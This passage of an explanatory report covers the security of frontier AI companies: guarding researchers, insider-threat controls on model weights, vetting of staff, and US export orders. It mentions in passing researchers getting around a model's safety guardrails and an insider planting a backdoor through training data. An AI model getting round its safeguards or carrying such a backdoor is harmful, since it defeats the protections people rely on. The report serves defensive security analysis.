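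These filings contain very little about anyone else, because the rules cover only a few senior executives and a company without publicly traded shares need not publish the figures. Shareholders would not be able to tell whether a company was guarding 50 researchers or none.

Keeping one guard outside one home around the clock takes about five full-time people and, at an assumed $50 an hour, costs $438,000 a year. Doing this for 200 researchers would cost nearly $88 million a year. A rich company could afford that, but many of those researchers would hate living with a guard outside the door.

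A company might get more from cheaper measures. Alphabet's 2024 spending on Pichai's security, divided among 5,000 staff, would come to about $1,660 each. That could pay for better locks, a camera and an alarm, and perhaps a share of a 24-hour phone line for staff. The company could then assign guards temporarily to anyone who receives a specific threat. This would leave most researchers with little protection against a surprise attack, but few of them are likely to face one.

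### Frazier's case for a federal programme

In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (2025), published nine months before the attack on Altman's home, Kevin Frazier called for the US government to do more to protect AI experts. Frazier, who directs an AI programme at the University of Texas School of Law, lists five inputs that determine the speed of AI progress: computing power, data, algorithms, energy and talent. He argues that laws and security measures guard the first four against foreign interference, while talent is "dangerously exposed".

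Export controls stop a rival from buying chips and trade-secret law discourages people from copying algorithms, but neither prevents violence, so they are weak parallels for protecting AI staff. The defence of power stations is a closer parallel because it aims to stop an enemy from destroying them.

Frazier relies more heavily on the history of nuclear scientists. He cites the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark for the claim that more than 100 have been "targeted" since 1944. Their definition covers scientists who were captured, threatened or injured as well as those who were killed. It would include the ten German physicists whom Britain held at a country house called Farm Hall in 1945, all of whom left alive. Over 81 years, 100 cases come to little more than one a year worldwide.

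The killings Frazier describes did happen. Yahia El-Meshad, who led Iraq's nuclear programme, was found beaten to death in a Paris hotel room in 1980, and unknown attackers allegedly assassinated four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. In June 2025 Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists within days. Frazier gives the number as at least ten in one place and nine in another, while an Israeli ambassador told the Associated Press it was at least 14.

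All of these victims worked for Iraq or Iran, whose enemies had reason to think they could get away with the killings. There is no well-documented case of the United States or the Soviet Union killing the other's bomb designers during the Cold War, when each could retaliate. An American AI engineer's position is more like that of an American physicist in 1960 than an Iranian one in 2010. The threat of retaliation deters less if the attacker can hide its involvement, for instance by hiring criminals. In 2022 the Justice Department charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with offering $300,000 for the murder of John Bolton, a former US national security adviser.

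The most ambitious of the several forms of help Frazier proposes resembles witness protection, in which the US Marshals Service guards witnesses and usually moves them and gives them new identities. He doubts that AI experts would change their names, but suggests that a researcher working remotely from a rural area might agree to move to a city with more police. He says the move would have to be voluntary, because the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict where people live. He also concedes that gathering experts in one city could make them easier to find.

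His second option is to subsidize AI companies that improve their own protection of staff. The third and smallest is to set up a channel for companies' leading people to tell the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about planned foreign trips, worrying emails and suspicious events.

### Why $80,000 a year is too little

To show that the programme would be affordable, Frazier cites an inflation-adjusted estimate that witness protection costs just over $80,000 per person a year. He accepts that protecting people who refuse to become anonymous would cost more, and the difference is very large.

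| Protection | Reported or assumed cost | Cost per protected person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Witness protection, as cited by Frazier | $80,000 a year | $80,000 |
| One guard post at one home, day and night | $50 an hour | $438,000 |
| Sundar Pichai, paid for by Alphabet, 2024 | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| Anthony Fauci, guarded by US Marshals, 2023–24 | Up to $15 million over 21 months | Up to $8.6 million |
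| Mike Pompeo and Brian Hook, guarded by the State Department, 2021–22 | More than $2 million a month for both | More than $12 million |

Fauci, the former US government infectious-disease scientist, received death threats over the Covid-19 pandemic. Pompeo, a former secretary of state, and Hook, his adviser on Iran, faced threats from Iran. Of the three, Fauci is the best comparison for a well-known AI scientist. His protection cost up to about 100 times Frazier's figure, according to an agreement obtained by the watchdog group Open the Books.

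Witness protection is cheap because the witness goes into hiding. The Marshals guard the witness around the clock while the danger is high, such as during a trial, but after that the witness lives under a new name and is expected to find work. An AI researcher who keeps publishing papers and going to the same office can't be hidden like that. At $50 an hour, $80,000 pays for one guard for less than four and a half hours a day for a year.

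Protection may still be worthwhile at the true price. Guarding 20 people at $8.6 million each would cost $172 million a year, which the US government could easily afford. But it would have to choose those 20 carefully, whereas Frazier's figure suggests it could afford to protect thousands.

### When an army may attack a civilian scientist

Frazier also proposes clarifying international law to make it harder for states to justify attacking AI experts. Under the rule of distinction, armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and may not deliberately attack civilians. A civilian loses that protection while taking a direct part in hostilities. The rule appears in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty to distinguish binds it as customary law.

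Lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation in hostilities. Under a test the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2009, the act must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people or property. The harm must follow in a single causal step, and the act must be meant to support one side against the other. Designing weapons normally fails the test because other people have to build and use them first. An engineer who trains a general-purpose model would remain a civilian even if an army later bought it. One who sits with a military unit and adjusts its targeting software during an operation might not, at least while doing so.

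Some experts whom the Red Cross consulted wondered whether a scientist with exceptional and potentially decisive knowledge, such as a nuclear weapons expert in the Second World War, should be treated differently. Frazier reads the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* as going further and treating scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants. In a 1989 memorandum, Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, thought the importance of the Manhattan Project's civilians had made them lawful targets in wartime, and that attacking such people would not be assassination. Frazier contrasts this memorandum with the manual, but he seems to misread it as finding that killing civilian scientists in vital weapons programmes would break limits on assassination.

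So American legal opinion is less reassuring for AI staff than Frazier suggests. Four technology executives, including OpenAI's Kevin Weil, also made their own status less clear in June 2025 by accepting commissions as US Army reserve officers. Reserve officers are combatants while on duty, whatever their civilian jobs.

An attack on a military target may lawfully kill protected civilians. For example, an enemy may be allowed to bomb a data centre that runs military systems if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. A strike on a researcher's family home is harder to defend because the researcher is the target and their children may be inside.

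These rules of war do not apply in peacetime, when a foreign agent who kills an engineer in California commits murder, whatever the engineer was working on. States that send assassins abroad already know this, so a clearer law of war would probably help only during an open conflict.

### Would killing researchers slow AI down?

Frazier argues that a few people are so valuable that their loss could delay progress. He points to the OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return after the board dismissed him in 2023, and to the billions that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, raised for a start-up that had shown almost nothing publicly. He also repeats Altman's claim that Meta offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But the sums that investors and rivals will pay for an advantage do not measure what a whole country would lose if one expert died, because another company may be only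 a few months behind.

Sutskever and Mira Murati, who are both on his list, left OpenAI in 2024, and the company went on releasing more capable models. This suggests that a large company can replace even famous researchers, though a resignation is much less disruptive than a murder, since people who resign can still be asked questions and their colleagues aren't afraid of being killed next.

The evidence from past weapons programmes on whether killing scientists slows them is mixed. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, less than five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, though it might have moved faster had he lived. After the 2025 strikes, the Israeli ambassador predicted a delay of several years, while David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that strikes could not destroy knowledge built up over decades.

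Intimidation has sometimes worked better. In 1962 and 1963 Israel sent letter bombs and threats to German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt. Most of them had left by the middle of the decade, partly because West Germany offered them jobs. Many AI researchers could also find work elsewhere. Frazier imagines an attack on a few experts at a party in the San Francisco area, after which others stay away from work, leave the field or move abroad. That is the most convincing part of his case, because the attacker would not have to kill anyone irreplaceable. Protecting 20 famous people would therefore not be enough if thousands of their colleagues were frightened.

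### Who should pay, and who would be in charge?

An economic argument for public money is that a company that loses a researcher bears only part of the harm if the country's defences depend on that researcher's work, so it may spend too little on protection. But a subsidy could easily pay for guards that rich companies would have hired anyway, since companies that compete for staff with enormous bonuses can also afford security. Frazier notes that people at poorly funded start-ups may have no private protection, and university researchers are often in the same position. If the government subsidises guards, it should start with these two groups.

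Deciding who qualifies is difficult too. Attackers could use a list of essential experts to choose whom to kill, and companies would lobby to get their own people on it. Assessing the threat to each person is more sensible than ranking people by talent. Britain has a committee that decides case by case who receives police protection, and it reduced Prince Harry's after he stopped being a working royal in 2020. He offered to pay for police himself, but the government refused to let private individuals buy police protection, and in 2023 the High Court would not let him challenge that decision. Under similar rules, an AI company could not pay for police to protect its executives, but a junior engineer facing a credible foreign threat could receive police protection for free.

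Whoever provides the guards can also take them away. In January 2025 President Trump ended government protection for Fauci, Bolton, Pompeo and Hook, although Iran was believed to be threatening the last three. He said they had made enough money to hire their own security. An AI researcher who depended on federal guards might hesitate to criticise the government in public.

Frazier recognises this danger and gives the example of Nikolai Vavilov, a Soviet geneticist whose work on crops was valuable to a hungry country. The Soviet state had opened a file on him by 1929, arrested him during an expedition in 1940 and let him die in prison three years later. Frazier therefore wants transparency, clear accountability and advice from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog.

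Yet one of his own examples shows how easily protecting talent can turn into controlling it. He observes that about 50 of the 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's models had spent time at American universities, and that the United States could have slowed the company by monitoring them and impeding their return to China, though he says he does not endorse this. DeepSeek's parent company reportedly took experts' passports, and a government could defend doing the same by saying it protected them from foreign spies.

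The information channel avoids most of these problems because it gives the state no power over where people live. It also gives companies information they can't buy, such as a warning that a foreign service has been collecting their employees' addresses. When American intelligence agencies learn that someone intends to kill, seriously injure or kidnap a person, they already have a duty to warn the intended victim. The channel would be safer if staff reported threats but not every trip, because a central record of where AI experts will be sleeping would be a valuable target for theft. It would still depend on whether staff trust the officials who receive their reports.

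## How can a company limit the damage one compromised employee can do?

Besides guarding its employees, a company can arrange its work so that none of them can hand over much alone. This limits the damage if someone gives in. As with the bank safes described earlier, it also gives attackers less reason to threaten staff, as long as the attackers know about the limit.

A company that publicises its limits on access to model weights should still keep secret the names of the people who can move them, because those people become likelier targets. If only 20 people can approve a transfer, a spy who once had hundreds of possible targets will concentrate on those 20, and they will need better protection than their colleagues.

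The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, has published a detailed draft of the strictest controls, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It describes measures that a company would have to start early to reach the top of RAND's scale by 2028 or 2029. Security officials at OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the draft, but that does not mean either company has adopted it.

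The personnel chapter assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access (SenL-1) to custody of the model weights (SenL-5). Staff at the lowest levels sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. From SenL-3 they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from SenL-4 they must give notice of travel. SenL-5 custodians also accept restrictions after they leave the company. Background checks also become stricter at each level.

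Most of the stricter controls are still proposals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the security of today's frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5.

### Access only as needed

The simplest control is to give people only the access their work requires, which security specialists call least privilege. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, recommends this as a basic principle in its *Issue Brief* on security practices. For example, if a recruiter can't open the training code, neither the recruiter nor someone who steals the recruiter's login can leak it.

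At the second of RAND's five levels for protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base access on a person's role. At the third level, access also depends on factors such as the project, the location and the condition of the device. Administrators receive extra powers only for a stated task and a limited time, after which the system removes those powers. A spy who steals an administrator's password overnight may therefore gain very little access.

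Employees tend to accumulate permissions as they change projects, so a company has to keep removing the ones they no longer need. An AI assistant that can read the whole codebase can also undo access restrictions, because it may show employees code they aren't allowed to open.

*CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (Security Today, 2026) summarises the US cybersecurity agency's advice on dismissing staff, which includes cutting off physical and remote access, recovering equipment and not letting the person back in without an escort. Cutting off access on the last day would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who downloaded Google's files to his own computer before he left. A company could narrow access as soon as someone resigns, though the person would still remember what they had already seen.

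### The dispute over OpenAI's code

Staff complained for years that OpenAI had not applied this principle strictly enough. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The repository's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

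The complaints began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and staff took them to senior leaders and the board. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, such as the closed environments where researchers test new models.

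OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It pointed to the stricter controls on its most sensitive work, mentioned earlier, and said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The complaints could still have been right about the past. In July 2026, the Hacktron researchers got into the shared repository by taking over employees' ChatGPT accounts, so a single login still gave access to a lot at that point.

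In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI said it was planning another "internal security sprint". The size of the August move suggests the company saw a serious problem, but Reuters does not report which weaknesses the engineers have fixed.

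### Separate projects

Compartments divide secrets by project, so that a spy who recruits one researcher gets one project's ideas. At RAND's second insight level, compartmentalizing just means making a habit of sharing sensitive results only with people who need them. At the third, each compartment has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement, and the company monitors information that moves between compartments. The fourth adds separate encryption for each compartment, enforced so that even a privileged administrator in one can't read another's files. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

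Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartmentalising information the main structural defence against an employee planted by a foreign state, because a company may not be able to identify such a person. Its weakness is that researchers talk to one another, and often need to. Someone trying to make training cheaper may have to know how another team changed the model's design. Friends on different projects can also tell each other things the company has tried to keep separate.

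On the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer secured much freer discussion at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Stricter limits on information might have reduced what he could give away, although he would still have known the parts of the design he worked on. They might also have delayed the bomb.

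### Two-person authorisation

Two-person authorisation means that two people must approve a sensitive action. This stops a bribed or frightened employee from acting alone, and it can also catch honest mistakes. The SL5 draft requires it for important operations on the most capable models and the keys that protect them. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the hardened rooms where staff handle protected information, and even a SenL-4 employee needs an escort there.

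A written rule is weak if one administrator can switch it off, so Thiergart and colleagues want technology to enforce it. One way is to split a secret key among several custodians. In the simplest version of a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. In some designs, each custodian's device does part of the decryption, so the complete key never exists on one machine.

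RAND recommends split keys at the third insight level and two-person access to highly sensitive insights at the fourth. Neither measure helps if one person controls two identities. In 2013, after Edward Snowden copied a vast number of files from the US National Security Agency, its director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. Reuters later reported that Snowden had persuaded colleagues to give him their passwords, but he denied it. If the report was right, a rule requiring two logins might not have stopped him. A hardware key is harder to lend without noticing than a password, and it is even harder to fake the presence of a second person in the room.

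The US government guidance behind the SL5 draft warns that two-person approval can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response. A company could therefore let one person shut a system down but require two to copy anything from it.

### An illustration with 20 custodians

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 500 people can each copy a model's weights alone, and that each has an independent 0.2 per cent chance per year of coming under an attacker's control. The chance that at least one of them does in a given year is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63 per cent. If the company cuts the number of people with this access to 20, the chance falls to 1 − 0.998^20, or about 4 per cent.

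If the attacker needs two of those 20, the chance of getting at least two is 1 − 0.998^20 − 20 × 0.002 × 0.998^19, or about 0.07 per cent. That figure is slightly too high if the two people are working for different spies who don't know about each other.

The low figure depends on the risks being independent, and they aren't if an attacker targets the whole team. The custodians may have the same manager, use the same messaging service and go to the same bar. Suppose there is a 1% chance per year of a campaign against everyone, in which the attacker has a 20% chance of gaining control of each person. Each person's average annual risk is still 1% × 20% = 0.2%, but the attacker is much more likely to control several custodians at once than if the risks were independent.

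| Who can copy the weights | Independent risks | One campaign against everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 500 people | 63% | 1.0% |
| Any one of 20 people | 4% | 1.0% |
| Any two of 20 people | 0.07% | 0.9% |

In a campaign like this, the second approver adds almost no protection, because an attacker who compromises one custodian will usually compromise several. The true figure is more than 12 times 0.07 per cent.

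The company can make a joint attack harder by choosing custodians from different teams and cities. The government guidance also suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Better still, the system could pick the second approver at random. If an attacker controlled two of the 20 custodians and used one to approve a request, the system would have only a one-in-19 chance of picking the other.

An honest approver can also fail by clicking "approve" without reading. If a colleague does this one time in ten, an attacker who controls one custodian and makes ten requests over several months has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, provided no refusal raises an alarm. Approvers therefore need a clear description of what they are approving and enough time to question it.

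### Limits on copying weights

A company can also make the weights physically slow to remove. The SL5 draft would keep them in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers, each within one building. Programs must pass tests and carry a digital signature before they run in an enclave, and engineers can't write code interactively there. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave each second, even if an attacker has defeated the other defences.

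If a model's weights take up two terabytes, someone could copy them out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but would need 185 days if the company limited the connection to 1 megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, so people could use the model, but a company whose models did much of its research might find this restrictive. The draft doesn't specify an exact limit.

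According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic already limits outgoing data through the network, but SL4 requires the limit to be enforced in hardware. An attacker who takes control of the network equipment may be able to remove a network-based limit.

Larger transfers out of an SL5 enclave would have to travel on encrypted drives that someone carries, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The limit on outgoing data also doesn't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. Nor does it stop a researcher from leaving with an algorithmic insight they remember.

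### Logging and monitoring

Logs record who opened, copied or changed something. The third insight level adds software that learns how each person normally works and flags unusual behaviour, and tools that try to stop sensitive files from leaving. At the fourth level, a company can also plant slightly different false details in each copy of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. Compulsory holidays can also help expose a leak, because a stand-in may notice something the regular employee was hiding.

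Good logs can also protect loyal staff. An employee who has given in to a threat can use them to show exactly what they copied, and a colleague under suspicion to clear their name.

But logging often catches people late. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Blocking the clipboard, another third-level measure, might have stopped that method, though he could still have photographed the screen.

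Because spies are rare, monitoring software will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one of 500 employees is a spy, and the software has a 90 per cent chance of catching that person but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others each year. It will flag about five innocent people and probably the spy, so roughly five out of six alerts will be false. An alert should start a quiet check by someone who knows the employee's work, well before anyone discusses dismissal.

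### Clean travel devices

A clean travel device is a laptop or phone that carries only what the trip requires and that the company wipes or destroys afterwards. It limits what a thief or border officer can take and keeps malware picked up on the trip off the employee's usual machine. At its third security level, RAND also recommends periodically inspecting sensitive devices, sometimes by taking them apart to look for hidden hardware.

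When an employee travels, the company should suspend their sensitive access for the length of the trip and make sure that they cannot restore it. Carrying an empty laptop gives little protection if the employee can still log in to everything, because someone holding them in a hotel room could order them to connect. RAND's fourth security level would have a similar effect by allowing remote work only from approved fixed places. The fifth level restricts researchers' travel, which would be much harder to accept in a field that relies on international conferences.

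### Sweeps for recording devices

A sweep team searches a room for hidden microphones and cameras. It can look behind furniture, scan for radio signals and use a detector that finds electronic components even when they are switched off. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend soundproof rooms and monitoring for radio signals and unknown connected devices. The SL5 draft goes further. It bans all wireless devices from its hardened rooms and also bans windows where safety codes permit.

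Radio scans miss devices that don't transmit. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a wooden seal containing a microphone that worked only when someone outside aimed a radio beam at it. The Americans did not find it until 1952. A modern recorder can save audio to a memory card instead of transmitting it, and the device allegedly hidden at OpenAI had a slot for one.

Sweeps can also miss a device that is only in place briefly. That device was there for about two days, so a monthly sweep on a random day would have had roughly a one-in-15 chance of finding it. Equipment that belongs in the room can be even harder to judge. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws that could have let attackers turn widely used conference-room control panels into listening devices, and a sweep team would have expected to find those panels in the room. For the most sensitive conversations, a bare room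 that nobody can enter alone is probably better than a full conference room that the company sweeps occasionally.

### Duress signals

A duress signal is a covert way for someone to show that they are acting under threat. It might be a second PIN, or a harmless-sounding phrase in a call to the other approver. The system should respond exactly as it would to a normal request while silently alerting a small response team and holding back the action.

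The hard part is hiding the delay from the coercer. If genuine requests to copy weights take two minutes and a request made under duress takes six hours, the coercer will know what has happened. Genuine requests therefore have to wait too, ideally for varying periods. A company could combine this wait with the testing and signing that SL5 requires before new code runs in an enclave, so that a request marked "awaiting review" would look ordinary. The system should never falsely confirm that a copy has succeeded, because the coercer may check.

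*Panic Passwords* (Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner, 2008) shows that the simplest design, with one normal password and one panic password, is vulnerable to a coercer who knows about the scheme and makes the victim log in repeatedly with different passwords. A long wait for every request reduces this risk, because the coercer has no immediate results to compare.

People may also forget a code that they have never used, or be too frightened to risk it. In 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission studied emergency PINs for cash machines and found no bank that had installed them. It thought they might put some customers in greater danger. An AI company has fewer users to train and can practise with them. It should never punish someone for failing to send the signal. The signal also comes too late to protect an insight that the coercer can demand to hear from the employee.

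### What staff learn, and whether it works

OpenAI's training warns staff about seduction, friendly strangers, offers of money and people listening in cafés. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, staff should not wear the company's logo outside the office and should use screen filters on public transport. They should also wipe whiteboards after meetings in case a spy has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. The company repeats these reminders on Slack. The report gives no comparable detail about the rules at Anthropic and Google.

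No published results seem to show whether this training changes what AI staff do when someone approaches them. The Google engineer who reported the woman at the gym did what a security team would want, but he might have done so without training.

Research on phishing gives some reason to doubt how much training helps. In the hospital study discussed earlier, training made only a small difference to failure rates. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Daniele Lain and colleagues followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Showing a training page to people who had fallen for a simulated attack did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable. However, a button for reporting suspicious emails worked well, and employees kept using it throughout the study.

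The phishing results suggest that training should aim for quick reports more than perfect judgement, though phishing is an imperfect guide because someone approached by a stranger at a playground has much longer to think than someone reading an email. Some rules are also easy to check. RAND recommends random spot checks of workspaces at its third insight level, and a company would learn more by counting unwiped whiteboards before and after a training session than by giving staff a quiz.

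### Speed, openness and privacy

Some controls disrupt work much more than others. If the 20 custodians together make 50 requests a week and each takes a colleague ten minutes to check, the checks take a little over eight hours a week across the whole company, which seems a small burden for protecting the weights. Separating researchers' ideas is much more disruptive, because it affects conversations that nobody can schedule in advance and may prevent some discoveries.

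RAND's experts disagreed more about whether strong controls were worth the expense than about the facts. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that the controls were expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at the first two of the five insight levels and noticeable limits at the third. The top two could change how the whole organisation works, and the fifth might involve living quarters on site.

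Competition makes companies reluctant to slow down for security. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Openness also helps companies attract researchers from universities and lets colleagues spot mistakes in each other's work, including dangerous ones. Dividing work into compartments could make misconduct easier to hide, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, as RAND recommends from its second security level upwards.

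Measures against insiders reduce staff privacy. RAND's fourth level includes reports on relationships, rules for social media and reviews of publications. Personnel records can also help, since grievances and conflicts precede some insider crimes. But the government guidance in the SL5 draft warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns, and it advises involving lawyers. Thiergart and colleagues don't know how much of the monitoring they describe would be feasible under California's privacy laws, which cover many AI employees.

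A file on employees' relationships could also become a blackmailer's best source of information. Someone hiding an affair, or a sexuality that their family would punish, might reasonably lie to the company, and a spy could then threaten to expose the lie as well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff which controls they would accept before tightening them. The most intrusive controls are easiest to justify for the few people who can move the model weights, provided they know the terms before they take the job.

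## How should staff with sensitive access be vetted?

Before a company lets someone move its model weights, it needs to judge whether an attacker already has a hold over that person or could easily get one. Vetters look for circumstances that have made people easier to bribe or coerce in the past, because they can't observe intentions directly.

### What a check looks for

Foreign influence means ties that another government could exploit, such as a parent living in that country or a stake in a company there. Debt makes a bribe more tempting, and concealed conduct, such as an affair or an old crime, exposes a person to blackmail. A check also covers contacts, such as a friend in a foreign ministry or a supposed consultancy that keeps paying for reports. Most people in debt never sell secrets, and none of these factors proves disloyalty.

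The US government has a published method for weighing such facts when it decides on a security clearance, which allows a person to see classified information. The method, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), has been in force since 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects including foreign influence, finances, personal conduct, drug use and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it.

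An official vetting an engineer who phones her mother in Shanghai every week would ask whether the mother works for the Chinese state, how close the two are, and how deep the engineer's ties to the United States are. Unpaid debts would count against her, but less if they came from an illness or a divorce and she was paying them off. The official would then judge her as a whole, considering how serious and how recent each problem is and how easily someone could use it to pressure her. If doubt remains, SEAD 4 requires the official to refuse her clearance.

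Concealing past conduct usually counts against a candidate more than the conduct itself. An affair that a spouse already knows about is of little use to a blackmailer, so SEAD 4 gives people credit for disclosing a vulnerability. It also forbids officials to infer anything negative from sexual orientation alone. John Vassall, the British embassy clerk, had no such protection when the KGB blackmailed him over his homosexuality.

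AI companies can borrow these questions, but they lack the government's powers to answer them, such as clearance investigators' ability to search official records. The clearance system also excludes many of the researchers whom companies most want to check, because a clearance normally requires US citizenship. And investigators can't safely interview someone's neighbours in Chengdu, so background checks are weakest for the countries that worry officials most.

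### Matching the check to the access

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the US online law and security policy journal Just Security, proposes that companies match the depth of each check to the harm the person's access could cause. The government already grades its own jobs this way.

| Access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration status and a search of government restricted-party lists |
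| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear abilities | A review of substantive contacts with certain countries |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling a model's safeguards | The most rigorous review, with a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from SEAD 4 and continuous vetting |

The idea of "substantive contacts" comes from the US rules on arms exports. These contacts include regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. Under the arms rule, nationality alone does not bar someone from access. The rule is an exemption written for approved foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so an AI company in California could copy the test but could not rely on the exemption.

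The article is about foreign employees, but its reasoning applies equally to citizens. The spies Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames were Americans, and a citizen who can copy the weights can do as much damage as a foreigner with the same access. The SL5 draft described earlier bases the level of everyone's background check on their job.

The tiers also leave out some people who matter. An engineer who picks training data may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the finished weights, and a senior researcher may know the company's best ideas. A company that adopted this scheme would need to put both in an upper tier.

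### When showing someone a file counts as an export

American export law already forces some companies to ask about their employees' nationality. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has legally exported it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, which determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada.

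This rule does not count US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. It therefore would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a permanent resident and former OpenAI employee accused of secretly recording meetings.

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities comply with export controls by using technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's guidance lists six parts of a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan singles out the few cases that need a licence and lets most employees get on with their work.

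AI companies have an extra difficulty because a model can produce controlled information that is not stored anywhere. For example, an employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive an answer containing controlled information. Just Security therefore recommends logging what staff ask internal models and what the models reply, whereas other industries mainly log who opened which file.

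Some employees will still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes their résumé, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Licence exceptions let companies share certain technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse all licences for Chinese nationals. The article suggests keeping those employees out of weapons-related tests while letting them use models for other work.

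The export control list currently has no entry specifically for model weights. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

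The order was a response to concerns about foreign access to the models, not to anything an employee had done. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain them, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safety guardrails, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

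On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, and certain trusted partners and their foreign staff, from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. He wrote in a letter that day that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

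The order's legal basis was doubtful. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, yet he applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who sends a prompt sees the answer but not the weights or the code, though it accepts that giving an employee the weights probably is a release of technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew it.

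That distinction between using a model and holding its weights is also sensible for vetting, but the June order did not draw it. For two weeks, the order treated a Canadian who typed a question into Mythos 5 the same as a Chinese national who could copy its weights. The withdrawal covered only those two models, so a company that wants to keep its foreign staff working through another such order would be wise to prepare a control plan.

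### What employment law allows

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate a person's character or way of life must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover and get their written permission. The person can ask for a copy of the report.

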